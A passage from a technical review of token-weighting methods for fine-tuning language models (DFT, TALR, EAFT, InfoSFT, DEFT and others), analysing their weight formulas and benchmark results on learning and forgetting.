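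Some of DFT's gain on the mathematics tests may also come from more reliable sampling rather than better mathematics. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with the probability they assigned it, and one unlucky draw can spoil a long solution. DFT makes such draws rarer by concentrating probability on tokens that were already probable. Comparing the models on their single most probable answers would help to separate the two effects.

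The mathematics tests measure the skill being trained, so they provide no direct evidence about forgetting. An experiment on programming provides more direct evidence, because its training data were 10,000 general responses from UltraFeedback. Plain SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. The average across eight programming languages fell from 57.8% to 57.6% with SFT but rose to 62.3% with DFT.

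DFT failed when the model had to learn facts. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries about facts in Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which reinforce what the model already predicts with high probability. The tokens of a fact the model has not learned have low probability and so receive little weight.

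### Polarised probabilities

Wu, Zhou and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the training tokens before and after training. SFT mainly raised the probabilities of the least probable tokens, while DFT left more tokens at both the highest and the lowest probabilities. DPO and the reinforcement-learning methods had a similar but much milder effect to DFT. After DFT, most of the tokens in the lowest group were commas and common words such as "the" and "let". Wu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model may learn better if it does not try to fit every grammatical word.

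The small pull on improbable tokens explains why many of them stayed improbable, but not why some became less probable. DFT's weights are never negative, so a token's own update never lowers its logit. The drops must come from updates on other tokens, which, as Li and colleagues note, can act in the opposite direction through the model's shared parameters. With SFT, an improbable token's strong pull on its own logit usually overcomes this interference. DFT greatly weakens that pull but barely weakens the interference from probable tokens.

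### From weighted examples to weighted tokens

FLOW (Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) was a precursor to TALR. It gives each training example a single fixed weight, computed before training, and weights easy examples more than hard ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, object that an example's average loss can hide a few very hard tokens. If a 100-token response has 98 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and two at 0.01, its average loss is only 0.10, so the response would look easy. Yet the two improbable tokens account for two thirds of the sum of 1 − p over all tokens.

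Lin and colleagues introduced TALR in September 2025 to choose a weight for each token. They start from two requirements: tokens with a higher loss should get less weight, and the weight should not collapse onto a few tokens. For n tokens with losses ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ, they minimise

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + τ Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to 1. The first sum alone would put all the weight on the token with the lowest loss. The second is smallest when the weights are equal, and the temperature τ sets how much it counts. Setting the derivative with respect to each wᵢ equal to a common constant gives

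ℓᵢ + τ(1 + log wᵢ) = constant

so wᵢ is proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/τ), which equals pᵢ to the power 1/τ. In practice TALR drops the requirement that the weights add up to 1, raises any weight below 0.01 to 0.01, and stops the gradient through the weight, as DFT does. Apart from the 0.01 minimum, TALR with τ = 1 is DFT, and as τ grows very large it approaches plain SFT.

These are the weights in the 100-token response with 24 improbable tokens:

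| Rule | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.95 | Improbable tokens' share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| TALR, τ = 2 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 58% |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.95 | 24% |
| TALR, τ = 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 11% |
| TALR, τ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 7% |
| Masking below p = 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

For each batch, TALR sets the temperature τ to the median of the responses' average token losses. The 100-token response has an average loss of 0.76, so in a batch of similar responses TALR would damp improbable tokens more than DFT does.

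### Weights that rise during training

TALR recomputes its weights at every step, so a token gains weight as the model learns it. Lin and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that starts with easy material and adds harder material later. They illustrate it with a recomputed mask, like ProFit's, that trained only on tokens with a probability above 0.2. The share of tokens above that threshold grew from the first epoch to the second. In a run on medical calculations, the share of tokens with a probability below 0.05 fell sharply in the first epoch and was close to zero by the second, so the model eventually learned most of the hard tokens.

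The temperature τ partly offsets this rise because it falls as the batch gets easier. A token's weight depends on the ratio of its loss to the typical loss, so it rises only if the token's loss falls proportionally faster than the typical loss. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If τ falls from 0.76 to 0.2, the weight increases from 0.02 to 0.03. If τ falls to 0.1 instead, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.01.

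Lin and colleagues report that a fixed temperature of 1 worked badly for Qwen3-4B on medical calculations. Accuracy never exceeded 21.7%, compared with 58.3% for TALR with the automatic temperature and 57.8% for plain SFT. They explain that τ = 1 gives hard tokens too little weight. But an automatic temperature below 1 gives them even less, so this explanation holds only while the typical loss is above 1. Most tokens in this dataset have a probability close to 1 from the start, and τ falls substantially during training. The reason for the failure is therefore unclear, but the result shows that DFT's weights, which did well on mathematics, can almost completely block learning on another task.

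### Two theorems about forgetting

Lin and colleagues support TALR with a theory that treats the model as a data compressor. An ideal code spends −log p on a token of probability p, so the average code length of a dataset is the same as the model's loss on it. Forgetting is then an increase in code length on the old data. They approximate a training step by

q_new(v) ∝ q(v)^(1−λ) × d(v)^λ

where q is the model's prediction, d is the distribution in the new data, and λ is a step size between 0 and 1. A lower learning rate corresponds to a smaller λ.

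The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The model already predicts the old data well.
- Only a few tokens in the new data need a large change in probability.
- An update aimed at those tokens changes the others only slightly.
- Each step is small, and no token in the smoothed target distribution has a probability of exactly zero.

For a fixed improvement D on the new data, the first theorem limits the forgetting F:

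F ≤ k₁D + k₂D²λ

Smaller steps reduce the second term but not the first, so the bound does not guarantee zero forgetting at any learning rate. Both constants increase with M, the largest change that any hard token requires, and Lin and colleagues infer that damping such tokens should reduce forgetting. But in the proof, M is the gap between a token's log-probability in the new data and its log-probability under the model. Giving the token a smaller weight makes the model close that gap more slowly but does not make the gap smaller, so the theorem motivates TALR without proving that it works.

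The second theorem fixes the amount of forgetting a developer will accept, ε, and gives the largest step that is guaranteed to stay within it:

λ_max ∝ ε/√s

where s is the average number of improbable tokens per example. Four times as many improbable tokens halve the safe step, and an example with 24 of them allows a step about a fifth as large as an example with one. Lin and colleagues use this to explain a result from their study of learning rates. Models that classified shopping results tolerated a higher rate when they trained on bare labels than when the examples also included reasoning.

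The square root of s comes from a loose step in the proof. An earlier line contains s/m, the share of improbable tokens in a response of length m. The proof then replaces s/m with s, which is valid because m is at least 1, but a tighter bound would keep the share. A bare label contains few improbable tokens, but they may be a larger share of such a short response. If so, the tighter bound would give no reason to expect a larger safe step. The assumption that updates on hard tokens barely affect other tokens is also strong, because the theory is meant to explain that kind of interference.

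### TALR on medical calculations

Lin and colleagues tested TALR on MedCalc, where a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical value, such as a risk score. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on about 10,000 examples with written reasoning. The general score averages IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, except that it omits HumanEval for the Gemma model, which was weak at it from the start. They chose the checkpoint with the best MedCalc accuracy in each run. The table gives averages over the three models at two learning rates:

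| Method | MedCalc at 1e-6 (%) | General at 1e-6 (%) | MedCalc at 5e-6 (%) | General at 5e-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.39 | 69.24 | 55.83 | 38.05 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 50.64 | 69.73 | 55.53 | 39.52 |
| LoRA | 18.13 | 49.04 | 26.55 | 48.27 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 19.83 | 72.68 | 40.12 | 64.43 |
| FLOW | 46.94 | 69.20 | 55.28 | 44.98 |
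| TALR | 50.11 | 71.69 | 54.17 | 50.18 |

At the lower learning rate, TALR's general score was on average 2.5 points higher than plain SFT's, and its MedCalc accuracy was 3.3 points lower. The differences varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-3B, TALR's general score was 2.8 points higher and its MedCalc accuracy 1.4 points lower. On Qwen3-4B, its general score was 0.4 points higher and its MedCalc accuracy 6 points lower. Lin and colleagues conclude that TALR and plain SFT both offer good compromises at this rate, which is fair for the averages but not for Qwen3-4B.

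TALR has a much clearer advantage at the higher learning rate, where it gained 12 points on general skills and lost 1.7 on MedCalc. Lowering the rate was still far more effective. Plain SFT at 1e-6 scored 19 points higher than TALR at 5e-6 on general skills, and less than a point lower on MedCalc.

Lin and colleagues also state that TALR consistently outperforms FLOW. On average, TALR preserved more general skill at both learning rates. With the Gemma model at the higher rate, however, FLOW scored higher than TALR on both MedCalc (55.0% to 53.5%) and general skills (34.8% to 34.3%).

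### Weights and finished updates

Li and colleagues (September 2026) note that a non-negative weight can strengthen, weaken or remove a token's own update, but cannot reverse it. Because weights act during training, doubling a token's weight at the first step also changes the model that produces every later gradient. Training then takes a different course, rather than producing the original change at twice the strength.

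Li and colleagues therefore propose a method, SCALE, that adjusts the update after SFT is complete. They train a LoRA correction BA in the ordinary way, freeze it, and add a gate λ that can differ for every token and every part of the network:

output = Wx + λBAx

Here x is the input to that part of the network. A gate of 1 keeps the correction as SFT learned it, a gate of 0 switches it off, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse it. The program then trains only the gates, by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions.

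They compared SCALE with several weighting rules, using the same mathematics data as the DFT experiments and LoRA throughout. The general score averages MMLU-Pro, BBH and OpenBookQA, which test knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the mathematics score and then the general score, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 / 25.7 | 10.0 / 39.3 | 22.0 / 43.9 |
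| Plain SFT | 15.5 / 31.2 | 21.9 / 41.0 | 20.0 / 48.2 |
| ProFit | 26.9 / 30.5 | 34.4 / 41.8 | 32.7 / 46.4 |
| DFT | 32.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 41.0 | 34.7 / 45.6 |
| TALR | 28.2 / 31.6 | 35.8 / 41.7 | 33.9 / 46.2 |
| Entropy weights (Diao et al.) | 14.4 / 32.2 | 22.7 / 41.7 | 19.8 / 48.4 |
| SCALE | 37.8 / 33.3 | 43.6 / 45.4 | 36.6 / 48.3 |

SCALE's row shows its best results, because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the gates and used the best one for each benchmark. Its lead in mathematics on the smallest model does not depend on that choice, since a single fixed range averaged 37.8% over three random seeds. It also helped that the gates could reverse or strengthen parts of the correction. When Li and colleagues restricted that model's gates to between 0 and 1, its score fell from 37.1% to 19.4%.

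Li and colleagues trained the gates on entropy alone, without any signal about which tokens were correct. When they used the usual cross-entropy loss instead, the model reached only 16.2%. Making the model more decisive was therefore enough to more than double its score, which supports the same explanation for part of DFT's gain.

The table gives little evidence that damping protects against forgetting. The general average rose under every method, so there was little overall forgetting to prevent. On that average, DFT, TALR and ProFit stayed within a point of plain SFT on the two Qwen2.5-Math models and scored 1.7 to 2.6 points below it on Qwen3-4B-Base. Entropy weights scored slightly higher than plain SFT on all three models, but their mathematics scores were also close to plain SFT's.

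DFT's advantage did not carry over reliably to programming either. Li and colleagues trained the same models on about 75,000 coding examples and averaged each model's scores on three sets of Python problems. DFT and TALR both beat plain SFT on the smallest model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, however, plain SFT raised the average from 39.7% to 45.7%, while TALR reached 40.7% and DFT 40.0%, so damping removed most of the gain from fine-tuning.

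## Which improbable tokens should still be learned

Damping can block useful learning, as it did when DFT and TALR removed most of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain from coding examples. Both rules weight a token by its probability, and a low probability can have several causes. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer its customers, and the model gives a probability of 0.02 to three tokens in the examples:

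- "That", at the start of an answer the model would have begun with "The"
- the name of a product that came out after the model's original training
- "30", in a sentence about how many days customers have to return goods, where the model has learned 14 from the company's old website

Skipping "That" does the company no harm, but skipping the product name defeats the purpose of the training. The model should learn "30" only if the example is right and the model is wrong, which can't be determined from the model's own prediction. DFT gives all three tokens the same weight. Li, He and colleagues also point out that a low-probability token can represent two different cases, and several groups have therefore looked for a rule that distinguishes between them.

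### Combining probability with entropy

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), which Diao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses entropy to make the distinction. When they plotted token probability against entropy, the high-entropy tokens were mostly abstract verbs, general nouns and words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "depends". Tokens with low entropy and high probability were mainly mathematical symbols, formatting commands and function words. Confident conflicts, which have low entropy and low probability, were largely names and rare terms such as "Jayden" and "modpacks", along with noise in the data.

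The company's three tokens would not separate cleanly on this map. If the model has no idea which product name comes next, its entropy is high, so EAFT lets it learn the name. If it confidently expects the name of last year's product, the new name is a confident conflict, just like "30" and "That". Entropy cannot distinguish a wrong expectation from a right one. Diao and colleagues warn that EAFT protects a model's confident errors along with its knowledge, and they don't recommend it for correcting outdated facts.

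The pilot study in the EAFT paper masked every token in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. Forgetting nearly disappeared on its benchmarks, and the paper concludes that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with masking the same number of other tokens, which the paper doesn't report. The comparison matters because a random mask achieved more than three quarters of STM's benefit on Gemma.

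A later run masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. This also prevented forgetting, but Qwen3-4B's mathematics average fell from 68.3% before training to 65.6%. Diao and colleagues infer that confident conflicts carry signals the model needs. But the model already predicts most very low-entropy tokens correctly, so the damage may have come from masking those.

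### How EAFT weights a token

EAFT replaces the mask with a gradual weight:

L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ, with w = H₂₀ / ln 20

where H₂₀ is the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens and ln 20, about 3.0, is the largest value it can take. Using 20 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary saves memory and barely changes the result (the correlation with the full entropy is 0.999).

Consider a confident conflict in which the target has a probability of 0.05 and a single rival has 0.95. The entropy is

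−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20

so the weight is 0.20/3.0, or about 0.07. At an uncertain position, where the target and 19 rivals each have a probability of 0.05, the entropy is ln 20 and the weight is 1. DFT gives both targets a weight of 0.05. Diao and colleagues argue that rules based only on probability may amplify the gradients of confident conflicts, but DFT damps this one slightly more than EAFT does. The two rules differ mainly at uncertain positions, where EAFT keeps the full loss.

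The entropy doesn't depend on which token is the target. If the target is the token at 0.95, the weight is still 0.07, so EAFT shrinks the loss on confident, correct tokens as much as on confident conflicts. In the 100-token response with 76 tokens at 0.95 and 24 at 0.05, suppose one other token holds all the remaining probability at each position. All 100 tokens then get the same weight, and the improbable tokens' share of the total pull stays at 86%. Here EAFT only scales down the gradient, and Adam largely undoes that scaling.

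The picture changes if 12 of the 24 improbable tokens are at uncertain positions with 20 equal options:

| Tokens | Share of pull, plain SFT | Share of pull, EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| 76 confident and correct | 14% | 2% |
| 12 confident conflicts | 43% | 6% |
| 12 at uncertain positions | 43% | 92% |

EAFT removes nearly all of the conflicts' influence but raises the combined share of improbable tokens from 86% to 98%. If improbable tokens in general caused the forgetting, EAFT should make it worse.

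Shrinking the loss on correct tokens has two possible drawbacks. Training on these tokens helps preserve the model's existing predictions, and EAFT weakens this effect, so other updates can disturb those predictions more easily. The weight partly corrects for this because entropy rises as a prediction weakens. If a token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and one other token holds the rest, its weight grows from 0.07 to 0.23. But if its probability falls to 0.05, the weight returns to 0.07 and the loss does little to restore the prediction. The second drawback is that EAFT does little to sharpen the model's predictions, and this sharpening seems to be the source of much of DFT's gain on mathematics.

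### EAFT's results

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems, with correct solutions from a much larger Qwen model. The mathematics score below averages AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. The general score averages MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to. Each cell gives the mathematics score in per cent and then the change in the general score in points:

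| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 / – | 43.8 / – | 34.5 / – |
| Plain SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 69.0 / −1.5 | 53.6 / −3.9 | 36.7 / −6.1 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / −2.0 | 65.4 / −2.4 | 40.4 / −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5 / −3.0 | 55.3 / −4.1 | 36.4 / −8.4 |
| TALR | 64.4 / −4.9 | 59.5 / −4.9 | 40.0 / −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

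EAFT preserved more general skill than the other methods on all three models and stayed within about a point of plain SFT on mathematics. The 32B result is the most convincing because plain SFT raised that model's mathematics score by 22.7 points, and EAFT kept almost all of that gain, whereas DFT kept about half. EAFT also prevented the loss of instruction following (IFEval was 78.3% before training, 74.2% after SFT and 78.4% after EAFT), although MMLU still fell by five points.

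The result for Qwen3-4B is weaker than it looks because most of SFT's forgetting was on one test, CLUEWSC, where the score fell from 85.2% to 74.5% with SFT but only to 83.7% with EAFT. On the other two tests, SFT lost an average of 1.1 points and EAFT lost 0.7. The reported SFT average is also slightly too low, since the three scores fell by an average of 4.3 points, not the reported 4.6.

Diao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using the same learning rate and number of epochs except where noted. These shared settings may suit some methods better than others. The runs lasted up to ten epochs, while the original DFT experiments on mathematics used one. The paper also describes TALR backwards, saying that it focuses on hard tokens and reduces the impact of easy ones. If the code followed that description, the TALR results would be meaningless. Either way, the poor results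 for DFT and TALR need confirmation.

EAFT also reduced forgetting in two other domains. After training on medical reasoning, a Qwen3-4B model's general score fell by 4.8 points with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT, while both methods raised its medical score by about a point. After training to use software tools, the general score fell by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT. The tool-use score rose only slightly, from 60.5% to 61.4% with SFT and to 60.8% with EAFT.

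### Independent tests and an opposing view

Other groups have found that EAFT behaves much like plain SFT on mathematics. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on competition problems, and EAFT's average score was within about a point of SFT's for each model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT and EAFT both scored about 23%, while DFT's loss gave 36%. They suggest that confident conflicts are too rare in mathematics for EAFT to make much difference.

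*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for EAFT. Plain SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of MATH problems from 65.1% to 54.8%, and EAFT lowered it to 55.2%. DFT raised it to 70.9% and TALR to 70.1%. EAFT therefore failed to protect the model's existing math skill, although math was also the skill being trained. The evaluation sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which favours training rules that concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens.

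Yu and colleagues also argue that training should emphasise confident errors and reduce the weight of uncertain wording, which is the reverse of EAFT's rule. In their example, an answer begins "The answer is, umm essentially" and ends in a number. The model is uncertain at "umm" and "essentially", where many other words would do, so EAFT gives those positions high weights. The model is confident at the number, where a mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

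RankTuner compares the target's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens with the expected rank, which is the average rank weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the expected rank is 1 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.05. A target in second place ranks worse than that, so RankTuner raises its weight. When 20 tokens are equally likely, a target ranked about 10th is close to the expected rank, so its weight barely changes.

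On Qwen3-8B, RankTuner reached 72.4% on the MATH problems, but in the mathematics runs Yu and colleagues also multiplied each weight by p, as DFT does. A confident conflict with a token probability of 0.05 then has a weight of about 0.16, three times that of an equally improbable token at an uncertain position but far below the 0.95 for a confident, correct token. Because improbable tokens stay heavily damped under RankTuner, its results mainly support DFT's side of the argument and don't show that confident conflicts deserve a large weight.

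An uncertain position can reflect bad data as well as something worth learning, which is a problem for every rule of this kind. In a test that inserted noise into the training text, a rule that favours high entropy placed 55% of the noise tokens among the highest-weighted 10% of tokens, while RankTuner placed 26% there.

### InfoSFT and tokens of middling probability

*InfoSFT*, from May 2026, weights tokens by probability alone and gives the largest weights to those in the middle of the range. It derives the weights by finding the update that brings the model closest to the expert who wrote the examples, given a limit on how much the model can change. An expert might phrase an answer in several ways, so the aim is to match the expert's probabilities instead of pushing the probability of every observed token towards 1.

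Let e be the expert's probability for the target token and p the model's. If an update rewards the token by u while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the token's odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of exp u, up to a constant that the strength of the penalty sets. The best reward moves the model's probability exactly to the expert's:

u = log[e/(1 − e)] − log[p/(1 − p)]

A reward becomes a weight on the SFT loss when multiplied by p, as in the derivation of DFT. The expert's probability is usually unknown, so *InfoSFT* replaces e with a constant of 0.93. This is close to the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. Since the logarithm of 0.93/0.07 is 2.59, the weight is

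w = p × max(0, 2.59 − log[p/(1 − p)])

where the minimum of zero stops training from lowering the probability of tokens the model already predicts well. The weight peaks at 1.31 when p is about 0.57 and reaches zero at 0.93. For "That", at 0.02, it is 0.13, a tenth of the peak. DFT would give "That" about a twenty-eighth of the weight of a token at 0.57, so InfoSFT damps it considerably less.

The constant gives the same reward to any two tokens with equal model probability, even if the expert uses one far more often than the other. Suppose the expert opens with "That" 10% of the time but uses the new product's name 99% of the time. If the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.02, the exact reward is 1.7 for "That" and 8.5 for the name. With the constant, it is 6.5 for both. When the examples come from an open-weight model, a developer could compute e directly, which might separate replaceable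 wording from new knowledge. *InfoSFT* does not test this.

A proof supports the rule, but only when every probability p is below about 0.13. That condition may be reasonable for whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny, but it doesn't hold for individual tokens, most of which have much higher probabilities.

The main experiments used the same kind of mathematics data as DFT's. These scores come from the models' most probable answers, without random sampling, on MATH-500 and then on 83 problems from the AMC school competitions, in per cent:

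| Model | Before | Plain SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2 / 34.9 | 61.6 / 31.3 | 59.2 / 30.1 | 66.2 / 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8 / 39.8 | 53.4 / 39.9 | 65.4 / 34.1 | 69.7 / 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 / 0.9 | 24.0 / 8.4 | 15.5 / 6.0 | 27.8 / 13.2 |

InfoSFT had the best score in every case. DFT beat SFT on every model when the models sampled their answers, but it trailed SFT in five of the six comparisons in this table, which confirms that part of DFT's advantage came from more reliable sampling. On programming, InfoSFT and DFT were about equal.

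The forgetting experiments in *InfoSFT* are better designed than most because they vary the learning rate for every method. The paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,700 chemistry questions, using five learning rates and one or two epochs for each method, and plotted chemistry accuracy against the average of HumanEval, IFEval and MATH-500. InfoSFT had the best curve, learning more than SFT or DFT for a similar loss of old skills. It also had the best curve on 4,000 examples of tool use, though plain SFT reached higher accuracy on the new task while forgetting more. These results suggest that a good weighting rule can do more than imitate a lower learning rate.

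### How much the model already knows

Whether a developer should damp improbable tokens also depends on the training domain. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared a family of losses

f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α

which pulls on the target's logit with strength p^α(1 − p). As α approaches zero, this becomes plain SFT, and α = 1 gives DFT. Larger values shift the strongest pull towards probable tokens.

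They trained models in three domains and measured how well each model could predict the examples beforehand. In mathematics, the average token probability was about 0.8. In medical reasoning it was about 0.5, and in puzzles where ordinary characters form pictures of letters it was about 0.01. The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow the same order:

| Domain | Before (%) | Plain SFT (%) | DFT loss (%) |
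|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five benchmarks | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, ten benchmarks | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles, exact answers | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The contrast on puzzles was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 35.2% after plain SFT and none after training with the DFT loss. A partial measure of similarity to the right answer fell from 44.9% before training to 10.2% with DFT, but rose to 82.5% with SFT. Li, Qiu and colleagues explain that when a model's preferences are mostly wrong, a rule that favours probable tokens reinforces its errors. DFT also did worse than SFT at training models to follow instructions in languages with little training data, but better on code.

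Model size had a similar effect. On general instructions, plain SFT worked better for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and DFT worked better for a 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, DFT's lead widened as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

These experiments suggest averaging the model's token probabilities over the examples before training, as a check that takes little compute. The average can identify a wholly unfamiliar domain, but not a few unfamiliar facts within a familiar one. For example, the response with 76 tokens at 0.95 and 24 at 0.05 averages 0.73, close to Llama's average on mathematics, whether the 24 improbable tokens are turns of phrase or new product names.

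Li, Qiu and colleagues also varied which tokens Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on. Under plain SFT, most of the harm came from the least probable 10% of tokens, and ordinary cross-entropy on tokens with probability above 0.2 did about as well as DFT on all tokens. Training on only the most probable 10% gave the best results. A model learns almost nothing new from tokens it already predicts, so the improvement must come mainly from bringing out existing ability. A higher mathematics score after damping is therefore poor evidence that the discarded tokens contained nothing worth learning.

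Their theory supports the same conclusion about strong and weak models, but it covers only the first instant of training and assumes that a weak model's predictions are uniform. Both the theory and the main experiments concern performance on the new task, so they show when damping blocks learning but not how much of the model's existing skill it preserves.

### A loss that adapts to uncertainty

Wang and colleagues set the exponent separately for each token, which avoids having to choose between plain SFT and DFT for a whole dataset. Their method, Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), gives a token the weight

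w = p^a, with a = Σ P(v)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. When the model strongly favours one token, a is close to 1 and the weight is close to DFT's. When the model spreads its probability widely, a is close to zero and the weight is close to 1, as in plain SFT. In their runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the average exponent started at about 0.65 on mathematics and about 0.05 on the letter puzzles, and rose as the model learned.

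The rules assign the weights below to four kinds of position. Only comparisons within a row matter, because Adam largely cancels the overall scale.

| Rule | Target 0.95, one rival | Target 0.5, one rival | Target 0.05, one rival | Target 0.05, 19 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| InfoSFT | 0 | 1.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| EAFT | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1 |
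| DEFT | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| RankTuner, with the factor p | 0.95 | about 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

DEFT damps the confident conflict about as strongly as EAFT and largely preserves learning at the uncertain position. Unlike EAFT, it keeps almost the full loss on confident, correct tokens. IDFT also combines probability and entropy. *PriFT* (2026), which compares such rules, describes IDFT as using a centred log-likelihood, which measures how far log p is from its expected value under the model's distribution.

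In mathematics, DEFT's results fit this design. It averaged 36.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 35.8% for DFT's loss and 23.5% for SFT, and it came close to DFT or beat it on the other three models. In medicine, the methods differed little and their ranking varied. On the letter puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B, DEFT solved 43.0%, EAFT 47.7% and plain SFT 0.8%.

The puzzle result warrants caution because Li, Qiu and colleagues got 35.2% with plain SFT on the same model and type of puzzle. Success at these puzzles seems to depend heavily on the training settings. Still, EAFT's high score makes sense, because a model that can't read the letters should be uncertain at most positions, and EAFT keeps most of the loss at uncertain positions.

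To test forgetting, Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and then evaluated it on ten medical benchmarks. It averaged 45.4% after DEFT, 44.1% after DFT's loss and 43.1% after SFT. They report an average of 41.9% for EAFT, but its ten scores average 44.7%. All these averages are about twice the model's average of roughly 22% before this training. The model probably learned to answer in the required form, so the test provides little evidence about forgetting.

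### Words that direct the reasoning

An April 2026 study of long mathematical solutions, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, gives reason to doubt ProFit's premise that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable wording. The case for masking these tokens outright rests on that premise. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and fine-tuned four smaller models on each set.

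Training loss was about 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions, against 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions. Yet the models trained on the gpt-oss solutions scored higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks, by about five points for three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. If improbable tokens were mainly noise, training on the set with more of them should have produced worse models.

Li, Xi and colleagues then looked at the 10% of tokens with the highest loss after training. The most frequent were words that direct the argument, such as "Thus", "yields" and "Check" in the gpt-oss solutions and "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek solutions. Before training, representative words of this kind had an average loss of 4.1 in the gpt-oss data and 3.5 in the DeepSeek data, or typical probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.03. After ordinary SFT, those probabilities rose only to about 0.17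 and 0.22. STM would mask most of these words, and even a mask recomputed during training with STM's threshold of 0.4 would exclude many of them throughout.

A word that directs the reasoning can still be replaceable. Replacing "Thus" with "So" usually wouldn't change the argument, but replacing it with "Perhaps" would send the solution in another direction. The study's word clouds favour common words, so they don't show what share of the high-loss tokens directs the reasoning. The study also doesn't report entropy. If the model has high entropy at these words, as the map by Diao and colleagues suggests, EAFT and DEFT would preserve much of their loss, while DFT would remove nearly all of it.

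Learning these words isn't always an advantage, either. The DeepSeek solutions often branched into a new idea without pursuing it, and models trained on them did the same. Li, Xi and colleagues removed the 20% of DeepSeek solutions with the highest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.4%, whereas removing the longest 20% of solutions lowered it to 54.5%. These branching words resemble the "wait" and "alternatively" that PSFT clipped. But the filter removed whole solutions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training skipped only the words.

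*InfoSFT* provides a more direct test of damping on long solutions. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions and scored its most probable answers:

| Training | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 16.3 |
| Plain SFT, two epochs | 52.4 | 20.0 |
| DFT | 38.1 | 8.8 |
| InfoSFT | 47.5 | 13.8 |
| Plain SFT, then InfoSFT, one epoch each | 50.9 | 20.8 |

DFT made the model worse than it was before training, and InfoSFT helped on only one of the two tests. *InfoSFT* attributes this to the markers that open and close reasoning, which had such low probability under the original model that neither rule taught it to use them. The words that direct the reasoning would have lost weight in the same way. DFT had beaten SFT on DeepSeek-R1 solutions in experiments by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, but they used a smaller model that specialised in mathematics and sampled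 its answers.

An epoch of plain SFT made the new format probable enough for InfoSFT to train on. But running plain SFT first may harm old skills. When Zhu and colleagues ran it before clipping, the first phase alone ruined instruction following. *InfoSFT* tested only mathematics after its two-stage run.

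## Other explanations for the forgetting

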